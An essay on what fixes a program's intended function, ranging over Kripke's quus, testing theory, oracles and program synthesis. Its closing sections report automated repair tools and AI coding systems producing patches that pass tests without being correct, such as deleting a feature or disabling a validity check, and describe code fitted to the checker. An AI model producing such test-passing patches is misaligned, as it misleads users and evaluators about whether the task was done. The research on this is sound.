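# What Fixes the Intended Function of a Program: Tests, Code, Specifications and Intentions

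## An adder and the question of what it is for

The intended function of a program is what it is supposed to compute, and people judge its outputs right or wrong by that standard. Someone who complains that a payroll system underpaid them, or that a calculator showed a wrong total, assumes that the program should have done something else. People usually agree on what it should have done, but it is harder to say what makes that the intended function. Philosophers of language, philosophers of computer science and software engineers have all worked on parts of this problem, which arises even for a routine that adds two numbers.

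Suppose a small shop totals two-item sales with a routine that takes two whole numbers and returns a single whole number. The staff have used it for a year, and every answer has been the sum of the two prices they typed in. The goods are cheap, and nobody has typed in a number above 56. Everyone calls the routine the adder.

The same record fits a second description. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) the American philosopher Saul Kripke made up a function that he called quus, or quaddition. In the version that Sider gives in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, a handout for students, the definition is:

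- x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Quus gives 5 if either number is 57 or more, so 57 quus 1 is 5, not 58. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 upwards, plus and quus agree on the 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs in which both numbers are below 57. They disagree on all other pairs, because a sum that includes a number of 57 or more can't be 5. Kripke's example is 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

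Quus is odd, but it is as definite as addition, and a programmer could write it in a couple of lines. The choice of 57 is arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out, people are finite and the numbers are not, so there are always numbers larger than any a given person has dealt with. If the shop had tried every pair of numbers up to a million, a version of quus that departs from addition just after a million would fit its record as well as addition does.

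In Kripke's own case, as Verheggen summarises it in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a person has so far computed only with numbers smaller than 57, and a sceptic asks what makes her sure that by "+" she meant plus and not quus. The sceptic aims to show that nobody means anything by any word. That conclusion goes far beyond shops and their software, but the example is useful without it.

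Suppose a clerk now types in 68 and 57. If the screen shows 5, the staff will call it a bug. But suppose a games company had ordered the same routine for a game in which any hand of 57 or more drops the score to 5. Its testers would accept the 5 and report 125 as the bug. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, "125" is correct in two senses. It is arithmetically correct, because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anyone thinks. It is also correct in what the article calls a metalinguistic sense, provided that the person who wrote "+" meant addition by it. The shop and the games company agree on every sum but differ over which function the routine has to match.

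### What a thing does and what it is for

In mathematics, a function is a mapping that pairs each input with one output. The vision scientist David Marr describes addition this way in his 1982 chapter *The Philosophy and the Approach*, as a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers that takes (3, 4) to 7. Quus also maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so calling the routine's function a mapping doesn't specify which mapping it is.

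Outside mathematics, the word "function" is ambiguous in a different way. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, points to the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines a function as "an activity or purpose natural to or intended for a person or thing". A thing's activity is what it does, and its purpose is what it is for. In Burgess's example, the inventor of the artificial Jarvik heart designed it to pump blood, and it does, so its activity and purpose coincide. A natural heart also pumps blood. If it is a product of natural selection and nobody designed it, Burgess holds, a Darwinian can say that it pumps blood but not that pumping blood is what it is for. The philosopher Karen Neander would disagree, since she holds that a biological part malfunctions when it cannot do what it was selected for, so a natural heart can malfunction even if nobody designed it. The adder had a maker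 and has users, so we can ask what it is for without settling that dispute.

Programs have functions in the sense of purposes, which philosophers call the teleological sense. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, call it a platitude that software has a function "in the teleological sense, rather than in the mathematical one". An adder involves both senses, because its purpose is to compute a certain mapping from inputs to outputs. We can therefore ask which mapping the routine computes and which it is supposed to compute, and if the two differ, the routine has a bug.

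One way to define function by activity alone is the causal theory, which the philosopher Robert Cummins put forward in 1975. On this theory, a thing's function depends on its physical capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives an example of where this goes wrong for things that people make. A phone app that should block calls from call centres starts to block the owner's friends. On the causal theory, the app has merely acquired a new function, because the theory provides no standard for calling the change a fault. The theory also cannot distinguish a function from a side effect, such as the warmth of the phone during a long call. If it were applied to the shop's adder, every wrong total would count as evidence of the adder's function instead of as an error.

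The rival account, the intentional theory, holds that a thing's function is whatever its designer or user intends it to do. This allows for bugs, because a program may not do what was intended. But the theory does not say where the function resides. If it is in the artefact, one still has to explain how code comes to have a purpose. If it is in somebody's mind, one has to explain how that mental state relates to the code.

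Some philosophers doubt that purposes belong in an account of programs. William Rapaport argues that a machine can run a program for adding natural numbers without "understanding" that it is adding. The purpose helps people read the code but doesn't affect how the processor runs it. Peter Suber had argued earlier that without goals and purposes, nobody could assess whether a program is correct. Both can be right, because although the adder can run without a purpose, we need one to call its output a mistake.

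Marr uses a supermarket cash register to show how a purpose can pick out a mapping. He asks why the register adds prices rather than, for instance, multiplying them, and answers that shoppers and shopkeepers already accept certain rules about bills. Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase leaves its price unchanged. The order in which the goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total, and neither does sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately. An item bought and then returned costs nothing overall.

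Quus breaks some of these rules. The order of the goods doesn't change the total, but a coat priced at 60, bought with nothing else, would cost 5. The total also depends on how the goods are grouped. Suppose they are priced at 50, 10 and 1. If the cashier rings up the 50 and the 10 first, they come to 60, and 60 quus 1 is 5. If the cashier rings up the 10 and the 1 first, they come to 11, and 50 quus 11 is 61. We can therefore rule out quus from the reasons for having a cash register before anyone has typed in a large number, whereas a year of correct totals for small numbers could not rule it out.

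Marr's rules don't single out addition, although he calls it a mathematical theorem that they define it. If 2 and 3 swap roles throughout ordinary addition, and −2 and −3 do the same, the resulting operation obeys every one of the rules but gives a total of 3 for two items at 1 each. To exclude it, the shop needs a further rule, such as that one more penny of goods always adds one penny to the bill. The odd operation doesn't occur to anyone, so nobody thinks to state such a rule.

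### The adder at six levels

"The adder" can refer to the shopkeeper's wish, a document, a piece of code or a machine on the counter. The logician Giuseppe Primiero distinguishes six levels at which one can describe a computational system, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts his list. For the shop's routine, the six levels might look like this.

| Level | What it is | The adder |
|---|---|---|
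| Intention | The problem that someone wants solved | The shopkeeper wants the total price of two items |
| Specification | A description of what the program must do | For any whole numbers x and y from 0 upwards, return x + y |
| Algorithm | A procedure that solves the problem | Add the digits column by column from the right, and carry when a column comes to more than 9 |
| Source code | The procedure in a programming language | A short routine in C or Python |
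| Machine code | Instructions that a processor can execute | Load, add, compare and jump instructions for one make of chip |
| Execution | The physical run | Currents switch inside the till, and a total appears |

Each level leaves choices open for the one below, since many algorithms can meet the same specification and many machines can run the same algorithm. Marr remarks that a child who adds from right to left and carries digits may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors in a supermarket cash register. Burgess notes that a mechanical adder carries one by turning a gear, while an electronic adder transmits a pulse. It can also be hard to tell from a program's code what function it computes. One program might add Arabic numerals and another Roman numerals. Both compute sums, but this may not be clear from their code until someone reads the symbols as numbers.

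Floridi and colleagues take a small program for factorials through similar stages. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) Their specification is "to obtain the factorial of an integer", and it comes with a function definition, "integers to integers", which gives only the type of the inputs and outputs. The corresponding definition for the adder would be "pairs of integers to integers", which is as true of quus as of plus. Only the word "sum" can exclude quus in the shop's case, just as only the word "factorial" can exclude similar alternatives in theirs.

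Each level sets the standard for the level below it, so when the two do not match, the fault lies in the lower one. The same wrong total can therefore come from faults at different levels. Suppose again that the till shows 5 for 68 and 57. A loose connection may have spoiled the run while the machine code was in order. The compiler may have made an error in translating the source code into machine code. The programmer may have left in a line from an old exercise that returns 5 for large inputs, though the specification asked for the sum. Or the programmer may have done exactly what the specification required, but the person who wrote it had misunderstood the shopkeeper. In that last case, the code is correct with respect to its specification, but the shop cannot use the till.

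Intention is the highest level in Primiero's scheme. A specification can be wrong about what the shopkeeper wanted, but the scheme has no standard for judging the shopkeeper's wish itself. Checking a specification against intention also differs from the other checks. One can compare code with a specification by mathematical proof, and a machine's behaviour with its code by running it, but comparing a specification with what a client intended would require access to the client's mental states.

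### Finding out and making it so

That last difficulty concerns how anyone finds out what a program is meant to do. A separate question is what makes this, rather than something else, its intended function. The two questions are easy to confuse because people answer both by pointing to the same things.

If the shop changes hands and the new owner finds the routine on an old computer without a manual, she can look for evidence of what it is for by trying some inputs, reading the code, or telephoning the previous owner. If the previous owner has died and the code is unreadable, her evidence is worse, but it would be strange to conclude that the routine had therefore stopped being an adder. The routine's function can also change without anyone discovering anything about the code. If she sells it to the games company, and the company adopts it for scoring hands, then returning 125 for 68 and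 57 becomes a mistake on the day of that decision, because the company has given the routine a different job.

The same item can also have both roles. A list of sample sums may be a clue to what the maker intended. If a contract states that the routine is acceptable exactly when it reproduces that list, the list is part of what makes an output right.

Kripke's sceptic asks what fact makes the quus hypothesis false, not how anyone could know that it is false. He concedes that the hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, and he grants perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about the speaker's mind and behaviour. A chapter of *Rule-Following and Meaning* puts the challenge in terms of a person whose understanding of a concept may have drifted over the years. The worry is that there may be no difference between drifting and staying the same, in which case there would be nothing for him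 to know.

This is the standard reading of Kripke, but not everyone accepts it. In the volume that Verheggen edited, Alexander Miller defends it and treats the talk of knowing and justifying as a dramatic device. Hannah Ginsborg disagrees. She thinks the problem starts with knowledge: if I cannot know that 125 is the right way to go on from my earlier uses of "+", then I do not understand the sign, and if I do not understand it, I mean nothing by it. If she is right, the two questions are more closely connected for people who follow rules than the standard reading allows. They remain separate for the adder, because a routine has no understanding to lose. Her objection does bear on the shopkeeper, who asked for a program that adds and presumably meant something by it.

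Several things might make addition the adder's intended function. The first candidate is its record of correct totals, which raises the awkward case of a program that a person or an automatic process produced only to match such a record. The second is the program text, which also covers inputs that nobody has tried. The next candidates are the physical machine that runs the program, the formal specification, and what the people who ordered the program wanted. The last is the rule itself, where the question is whether a shopkeeper who says "add them up" has said anything that excludes quus.

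## What a finite set of tests settles

The shop's year of correct totals amounts to a long series of tests. A test case pairs an input with the output someone expects, and a routine passes if it returns that output. We can see how much a record of passes can settle by considering an adder so small that we can count every function it might compute.

### Counting the rivals

A 2-bit adder takes two numbers from 0 to 3 and returns a number from 0 to 3. Sums above 3 wrap around, so 4 becomes 0, and 3 + 3 gives 2. There are 16 input pairs and four possible outputs for each, so there are 4¹⁶ = 4,294,967,296 possible functions, one of which is addition. Each passed test on a new pair fixes one output and leaves a quarter of the remaining functions. After ten such tests, six pairs are untested and 4⁶ = 4,096 functions still match every result.

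For any untested pair, those 4,096 functions split evenly among the four possible outputs. If 3 and 3 is untested, 1,024 of them return 0 for it, and the same number return each of 1, 2 and 3. Ten correct answers therefore give no reason, by themselves, to expect 2 when that pair is tested. Most people would still expect 2, because they assume that someone built the program to add, or that nobody would build anything as irregular as the alternatives.

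Six more passes leave only addition, provided that the routine always returns the same answer for the same pair. Tests can therefore settle which function a routine computes if the domain is small enough. But a 32-bit adder has 2⁶⁴ input pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a machine that checked a billion of them a second would need about 585 years. If there is no limit on the size of the numbers, no amount of time is enough. Infinitely many incorrect programs fit any finite list of correct sums. One returns the right sum everywhere except at a single pair not on the list, where its answer is 1 too high. Another is 2 too high there, another 3 too high, and so on.

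In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to exhaustively test a circuit in his university's machine that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, which would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed a slower rate and got 30,000 years. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but hardware is still too slow to test a 32-bit adder this way, let alone a 64-bit one.

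Dijkstra also asked why anyone should care about all those multiplications, since the machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them before it wore out. He answered that programmers write "the product" without knowing which numbers will be multiplied, and they can do so safely only if every multiplication is right. The shop is in the same position because it does not know what its customers will buy.

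From this he drew his well-known conclusion that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". The sixteen tests of the 2-bit adder are a trivial exception. More importantly, Dijkstra was arguing about a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box. In the lecture he added that someone who studies the inside may be able to conclude that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. That reduces the number of tests needed, and he saw no reason why, for software, that number should not fall to zero.

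### When a few tests are enough

Suppose the shop somehow knows that its routine returns ax + by + c for some fixed numbers a, b and c. Three tests are then enough to determine whether it adds. If 0 and 0 give 0, then c is 0. If 1 and 0 give 1, then a is 1, and if 0 and 1 give 1, then b is 1. Infinitely many functions have this form, and the three tests exclude all of them except addition.

*A General Testability Theory* (Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal, 2013) gives an example with a much more varied class. It contains every program from integers to integers whose output always rises as the input rises, and every program whose output always falls. To find out whether a program from this class is rising, it is enough to run it on 3 and 5 and see which output is larger. These two tests don't reveal which function the program computes, but they are sufficient because the border between correct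 and incorrect programs is simple, however complicated the programs may be.

In 1982 the computer scientists Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin defined two properties of test sets that make the role of such prior knowledge exact. Bergadano and Gunetti, in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, restate them along these lines:

- A set of inputs T is **reliable** for a program P, with respect to a correct program C, if agreement on T implies agreement everywhere. That is, if P(x) = C(x) for every x in T, then P and C compute the same function.
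- A set of inputs T is **adequate** for P, with respect to a set of alternative programs, if it is reliable for P with respect to every program in that set.

Whether a set of inputs is reliable depends partly on whether the routine is correct. If the routine is correct, every set is reliable, even the empty set, because P and C agree everywhere. If the routine is faulty, a set is reliable only if it contains an input on which the routine goes wrong. A tester who has seen only passes therefore can't tell whether her set is reliable unless she already knows whether the routine is correct.

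A test set T is adequate for P if each alternative either computes the same function as P or differs from it on some input in T, so adequacy doesn't depend on knowing which program is correct. Suppose the alternatives to addition are multiplication and taking the larger of the two numbers. The pair (2, 2) does not separate addition from multiplication, since both give 4. The pair (1, 2) separates addition from both alternatives, so it is an adequate set by itself. If we add quus to the alternatives, we also need a pair that includes a number of 57 or more. An adequate set is also reliable if the alternatives include a correct program, but someone has to draw up the list of alternatives. Bergadano and Gunetti remark that without a specification the correct program is merely "the one the tester has in mind", which they call not very informative.

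They also connect adequacy with learning from examples. Suppose a learner sees inputs and outputs one at a time and guesses after each which program produced them. She knows the program is either an ordinary adder or an adder with a ceiling, which returns the sum when both numbers are below some limit and 0 otherwise. The limit can be any positive whole number. She guesses "ordinary adder" until an unexpected 0 appears. If the program is an ordinary adder, her guess is right from the start and never changes. But she can never be sure of it, because an adder with a ceiling higher than any number she has seen would fit the examples just as well.

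Finite identification, which E. M. Gold defined in 1967, is stricter, because after finitely many examples the learner must be able to tell that her guess is right and ignore any further examples. Bergadano and Gunetti observe that a test set is adequate for a program exactly when a learner can finitely identify the program from the examples in the set. So no finite set of sums is adequate for addition if the candidates include adders with a ceiling. Bergadano and Gunetti also note that every approach to learning they discuss requires someone to fix the class of candidates beforehand. In a neural network, for instance, the network's structure determines the class.

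In *Testing can be formal, too*, the computer scientist Marie-Claude Gaudel argues that testers should never present a test set without its test hypotheses, the assumptions about the program under which passing the tests implies correctness on all inputs. One common kind, a uniformity hypothesis, is that if the program is right for one input in a certain part of the input domain, it is right for every input in that part. For an addition program, a tester might assume this for all pairs of numbers that need no carrying and again for all pairs that do, and then try one pair of each sort. A regularity hypothesis is that if the program is right for all inputs up to a certain size, it is right for larger ones too.

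The shop relies on an unstated regularity hypothesis. Suppose the staff have tested their routine on every pair of numbers up to 56, and it was right each time. The hypothesis is that a routine that is right on all these pairs is right on every pair, and if that holds, theirs adds. The hypothesis is false of quus, which passes the same tests.

The more a tester assumes about a program, the fewer tests she needs. She can assume almost nothing and try every case that the specification covers, or she can assume that the program is correct and try none. Gaudel points out that both extremes are logically sound, since each accepts every correct program and rejects every incorrect one if its assumption holds. Useful testing lies somewhere between them.

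Even a tester who tries every input has to assume that the program behaves like a mathematical function, with no internal state that could change its answers. This assumption is part of Gaudel's minimal hypothesis. A routine that counted its calls and returned 0 on every thousandth call could pass all sixteen tests of the 2-bit adder. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a machine may give either a right or a wrong answer to the same input. It might answer correctly on every test, so even an infinite set of tests could fail to expose the fault.

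### Two adders that a few tests can check

Test hypotheses are more convincing when they come from knowledge of how a device works. A serial adder adds two binary numbers one column at a time, starting with the lowest bit. At each step it receives one bit of each number, outputs one bit of the sum, and stores only whether to carry 1 into the next column. It is a finite-state machine with two states, "carry 0" and "carry 1", which are enough to add numbers of any length.

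Suppose a sealed device takes its input in the same way, and we know it has at most two states. Seven sums are then enough to prove that it adds: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 1 + 0, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 3 + 3. We reset the device before each sum and run it for three columns.

In its starting state, the device outputs 0 for a column of two zeros. After a column of two ones, it outputs 1 for a column of zeros, so it must have moved to a different state. Because it has only two states, its output for a column of zeros always shows which one it is in. There are four possible columns (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1). The seven sums test each of them in both states and follow it with a column of zeros to show which state the device moved to. This fixes the device's output and next state in every situation, which proves that it is the serial adder.

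Edward Moore began the study of such experiments on sealed machines in 1956. The seven sums come from a method in Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978). The method compares a known machine that has n states with an unknown one that has at most m. For Chow, the known machine is the design that engineers want to check, and the unknown one is the correct version. Somebody has to estimate m, usually from the design, because, as Chow observes, the engineers do not yet have the correct version.

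Chow also explains why exercising every part of a machine once is not enough. The single sum 108 + 90 = 198 takes the serial adder through all four kinds of column in both states. A faulty device that fails to clear its carry after a column of zeros would still pass this test, because the only such column it processes while carrying is the last one. The fault appears when the device adds 1 + 1 over three columns and outputs 6.

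If we know less about the device, we need many more tests. Consider a rival that adds correctly except that it loses the carry from column k to column k + 1. It needs 2k + 1 states to count the columns up to that point and remember the carry. That is at least three, so a limit of two states rules out all such rivals in advance. To rule out a loss after column 32 by Chow's method, we would have to allow for 65 states. If we allow for m states, the method requires 7 × 4ᵐ⁻² sums for this adder, which is about 6 × 10³⁸ when m is 65.

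A single sum is enough to catch the same rival if we instead assume that the only possible fault is one lost carry somewhere in the first thousand columns. Adding 1 to a binary number made of a thousand ones forces a carry through every column.

Any real device has a limit on its number of states because its hardware is finite. But Peleska (2008) notes that this limit is too large for testing based on it to be practical. A rival adder that loses the carry after column one million needs about two million states, which 21 bits of memory can represent.

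A ripple-carry adder has a small circuit, called a cell, for each column. Each cell receives one bit of each number and the carry from the cell on its right, so it has eight possible input combinations. It outputs a sum bit and a carry for the cell on its left. Suppose that at most one cell is faulty, meaning that it always gives a wrong output for some of these combinations. Eight test patterns are then enough to detect any such fault, however many cells the adder has. For four cells, the patterns look like this.

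| Carry into the rightmost cell | x | y | What each cell receives (x bit, y bit, carry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 0000 | 1111 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1111 | 0000 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0000 | 1111 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1111 | 0000 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1111 | 1111 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 | 0101 | 0101 | from the right: 1, 1, 0, then 0, 0, 1, and so on |
| 1 | 1010 | 1010 | from the right: 0, 0, 1, then 1, 1, 0, and so on |

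The patterns work because every error changes the output. A wrong sum bit appears in the result. A wrong carry changes the sum bit of the next cell, which by assumption works properly, or appears as the final carry. It is therefore enough to give every cell all eight input combinations. In six of them the carry out equals the carry in, so all the cells can receive the same combination at once. Each of the other two produces the carry that the other needs, so neighbouring cells can alternate between them. With 32 cells there are 2,097,120 ways for exactly one cell to be faulty, and the eight patterns rule out all of them.

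If two cells are faulty, the eight patterns can fail to detect the faults. Suppose the rightmost cell sends out the wrong carry for 0, 0, 0 and for 1, 1, 0, and its neighbour puts out the wrong sum bit for 0, 0, 0 and for 0, 0, 1. The errors cancel in all eight patterns, but the adder returns 4 for 0 + 2. In the framework of Rodríguez and colleagues, an assumption about faults helps define which machines are possible. Anyone who assumes a single faulty cell excludes this adder, and has to justify that from what is known about the chip and how it was made.

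### Rivals that a programmer might have written

Early researchers looked for a general criterion for selecting ideal test data for any program. According to the survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion could meet both of their requirements, and researchers turned to practical approximations.

One of these approximations is mutation testing, which derives the rivals from the program. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change. If the shop's routine is the line `return x + y`, its mutants might return x − y, x × y or x + x. The tester has to find inputs that separate the original from every mutant, except mutants that compute the same function. The pair (2, 3) separates the original from all three, whereas (2, 2) separates it only from x − y, because the other two mutants also return 4.

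Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, describe what must be true for a finite set of tests to establish that a program is correct. They assume a competent programmer, whose program is either correct or close to a correct one. They also assume what they call the coupling effect, which is that tests that distinguish a program from its simplest mutants also distinguish it from the other programs close to it.

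They proved this for some restricted kinds of program. The simplest can only take lists apart and recombine the pieces. A single test is adequate for well-formed programs of this kind. If all the items in the input are different, you can tell from the output where each piece came from, and two such programs that agree on this input agree on every input. They also proved the coupling effect for decision tables, which list the actions to take under various combinations of conditions, as long as no two rules in a table lead to the same set of actions. To show that they could not simply drop this restriction, they gave two tables with four conditions each. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs distinguish the first table from all its mutants. The second table agrees with the first on those eight but differs on another input.

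No automatic method can produce such tests for programs in general. If one could, we could decide whether any two programs compute the same function, by generating the tests for one and running both programs on them. But no method can decide this for all programs.

Mutation testing also depends on which program text the tester mutates. Suppose the shop's routine contains the leftover line that returns 5 if either number is 57 or more. One mutant replaces 57 with 58, so its output differs from the original's only when the larger number is 57. To tell the two apart, the tester has to try such a pair, and she sees a 5 where she expected at least 57. But if she cannot see the routine and chooses inputs to detect mutants of `return x + y` instead, she may never try so large a number.

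Deciding which rivals deserve attention partly means judging what people are likely to write. Hillel (2021), in *Program Spaces and Interesting Counterexamples*, imagines guessing a function on lists of numbers from three tests, in which it appears to return the largest item. One rival returns the largest item unless the list contains 19, in which case it returns 19. Hillel calls this rival spurious because nobody would need it. Another returns the number furthest from zero, so it gives −4 for the list 3, −4, 1, and a reasonable person might well want that. If someone was supposed to write this second rival but wrote a function that returns the largest item, writing more tests won't help them, because they have misunderstood the task and will test for the wrong thing.

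### Who decides which answer is right

A test needs an expected output as well as an input. In testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is right, which may be a person, a second program or a specification. Gaudel describes how hard it can be to find one. In numerical analysis, people may not know the expected results for every input. Judging a compiler's output would require deciding whether two programs are equivalent, which is impossible in general.

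Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, complain that earlier theories of testing mostly took the oracle for granted. They call an oracle complete if it passes every correct result, and sound if every result it passes is correct. An oracle that passes everything is complete, so completeness alone is of little use. An oracle can also be too strict. If the expected result is 1⅓, it may reject 1.3334 even though that is accurate enough for the job. A cashier might check the till by working out only the last digit of each total. Her method is complete, since a correct total always has the right last digit. But it is not sound, because she would accept 5 as the total of 68 and 57, which is 125.

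She could use a second adder instead, but then someone has to vouch for the second adder. She could also save the till's answers from last year and compare new answers with them. Programmers do this to find out whether a change has broken anything, but the method would preserve any mistake the till was already making.

A failed test depends on the oracle too, because it reveals a bug only if the expected output was right. So even showing the presence of bugs, which Dijkstra concluded tests can do, requires a judgement that does not come from the test. If someone had put a scoresheet from the games company in the shop's test file by mistake, a correct adder would fail on 68 and 57.

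Staats and colleagues explicitly base their theory on a specification that is a "perfect notion of correctness", rather than a document, which might contain errors. They treat an oracle as an approximation to this specification. They therefore assume that there is already a fact about what the program should do. They explain how tests bear on that fact but do not try to explain the fact itself.

The shop's record therefore can't make addition the routine's intended function. The staff had to know what a correct total was before they could count the year's totals as correct. To draw conclusions about sums nobody has tried, they also have to ignore some of the other functions that fit the record. They can use tests to choose among the remaining functions, but something other than the tests must determine which functions remain.

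Even a contract whose whole standard is a list of sample sums settles the correct answer only for the pairs on that list. If every number in those sums were below 57, a supplier who delivered a program that computes quus would have kept to the contract, and the shop would have no grounds to complain about its answer for 68 and 57.

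## Programs made to pass tests

Somebody wrote the shop's routine to add numbers, and the tests came afterwards. Tests can also come first. A person supplies some inputs with the outputs she expects, and an automatic search or a learning process produces a program that fits them. Infinitely many programs fit any finite list of sums, so the process needs some way to choose one. What the program returns for a pair outside the list depends on how the process chooses.

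### How the process chooses

Suppose the list contains three sums: 1 and 2 give 3, 2 and 2 give 4, and 10 and 7 give 17. A simple search might build expressions from x, y, whole numbers, plus, minus and times, and try the shortest first. It finds x + y, though with only the first two sums it could have stopped at x + 2. No expression in this language computes quus, because the language has no "if". But it can express x + y + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 10), which fits all three sums and gives 256,601 for 68 and 57. The search returns x + y instead of this expression only because x + y is shorter.

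The restricted language excluded quus, and the ranking by length excluded the long expression. Whoever designed the search chose both restrictions, believing that people usually want something short and regular, and did not derive them from the list of sums. A games company that wanted quus would never get it from this search, however many examples it supplied.

Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research used both devices in a spreadsheet tool described in 2011, and Microsoft brought the idea to Excel 2013 as Flash Fill. The user types the result she wants for a row or two, and the tool fills in the rest of the column. Suppose she types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". She may want the last word, the second word, everything after the first space, or the last eight characters. These rules give "Bach", "Sebastian", "Sebastian Bach" and "ian Bach" for "Johann Sebastian Bach". Gulwani's system searched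 a small language for cutting and joining pieces of text, and it ranked the programs that fitted the examples, with simpler ones first. The user could correct a wrong entry further down, and her correction became another example.

A language model's training on existing code makes some programs more likely than others for a given request, which has much the same effect as an explicit ranking of candidates, though nobody wrote one. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. A typical model writes a program that keeps one copy of each number, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted to remove every number that repeats would expect 1, 3, 4. The model's program and the one this user wanted both pass any test in which no number repeats.

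### A network that learns to add

A neural network can learn to add from examples without anyone writing the line x + y. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs match the examples.

A very small network could have two units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Given two numbers x and y, the first unit receives x + y and the second receives x + y − 112. The network returns the first unit's output minus the second's. If neither number is above 56, the sum is at most 112, so the second unit outputs 0 and the network returns the correct sum. For 68 and 57, the units output 125 and 13, so the network returns 112, as it does for every pair whose sum is 112 or more.

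If the training examples contain no number above 56, this network makes no errors on them. Training in its basic form changes weights only in response to errors, so it would leave the network as it is. It would also leave unchanged a network with only the first unit, which adds correctly however large the sum. Both networks fit the examples equally well, so which one training produces depends on the network's design and its initial weights.

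Larger networks usually read numbers as strings of digits, and the corresponding limit for them is the number of digits. Networks trained to add short numbers have often made mistakes with longer ones, although better ways of encoding each digit's position have considerably increased the length they can handle.

Such a network may add in a way that looks nothing like adding in columns. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reverse engineered three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers on a generalised helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward. On their account, the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices for the two numbers into the helix for the answer. Turning a clock hand through one angle and then another adds the numbers but drops whole turns, so 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.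 Something besides the angle therefore has to keep track of size. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked their account by changing the models' internal values. As with the serial adder, knowing how a network works may support a test hypothesis about sums nobody has tried.

### Three ways to go wrong

Automated program repair is an older example of programs made to pass tests. A repair tool takes a faulty program that fails at least one of a set of tests and changes the code until all the tests pass. Researchers call such a change a plausible patch, since it may not be correct. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports two earlier studies of these patches. In 2015, Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches they examined amounted to a single change that deleted the functionality in question. If a till crashes whenever someone enters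 a refund, deleting the refund feature stops the crash, and the new program passes unless some test checks that refunds work. Also in 2015, Martinez and colleagues examined 84 plausible patches for real bugs in Java programs and found only 11 that were correct.

A similar problem appeared when language models began to write code. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded the tests for HumanEval, a widely used set of short programming tasks, about eightyfold. Code models' scores fell because some of their programs had errors that the original tests missed.

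It helps to be exact about what can go wrong. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe a user's intent as a set of programs, namely all those that do what she wants. It is a set because there are generally many ways to achieve the same thing. They point out that nobody can directly test whether a program belongs to it, since only the user knows what she wants and she may not be able to read code. A test suite also picks out a set of programs, those that pass. The two sets can fail to match in two ways, and a program can also get into the passing set by the wrong route:

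- **The tests are too weak** if some program passes that the user would not accept. If every test uses numbers below 57, quus passes.
- **The tests are too strict** if some program fails that the user would accept. A test might call the routine by the name `add_prices`, which nobody had mentioned to the programmer.
- **The program is fitted to the checker** if it passes because of something about the tests that has nothing to do with the task. A routine might store the answers in the shop's test file and return 0 for everything else.

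A test suite can be both too weak, accepting incorrect programs, and too strict, rejecting correct ones. Whether a program was fitted to the tests depends on how it came to pass them, so comparing the programs that pass with the programs that are correct won't always answer this.

### Wrong programs that pass

Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of tasks published in 2023 for comparing AI systems that write code. Each task comes from an issue, or problem report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives the issue and the code from before it was fixed, and writes a patch without seeing the tests. The patch must pass the tests that failed before the human fix, without breaking those that already passed. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, if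 the tests that used to fail now pass, "this means the edit solves the issue".

Wang and colleagues checked that inference on 877 passing patches from three tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed. When they ran all the tests in each project, 68 patches failed. They then asked a language model to write tests that would give different results for a patch and the human fix, and it succeeded for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference need not be an error, so they examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not judge the other 51 because the issue didn't cover the behavior that differed. They estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

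One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that reported an error about imaginary coordinates when a user had entered real ones. The patch removed the error by disabling the check under the conditions described in the issue. The library then accepted real coordinates under those conditions, but it also accepted imaginary ones, which it was supposed to reject.

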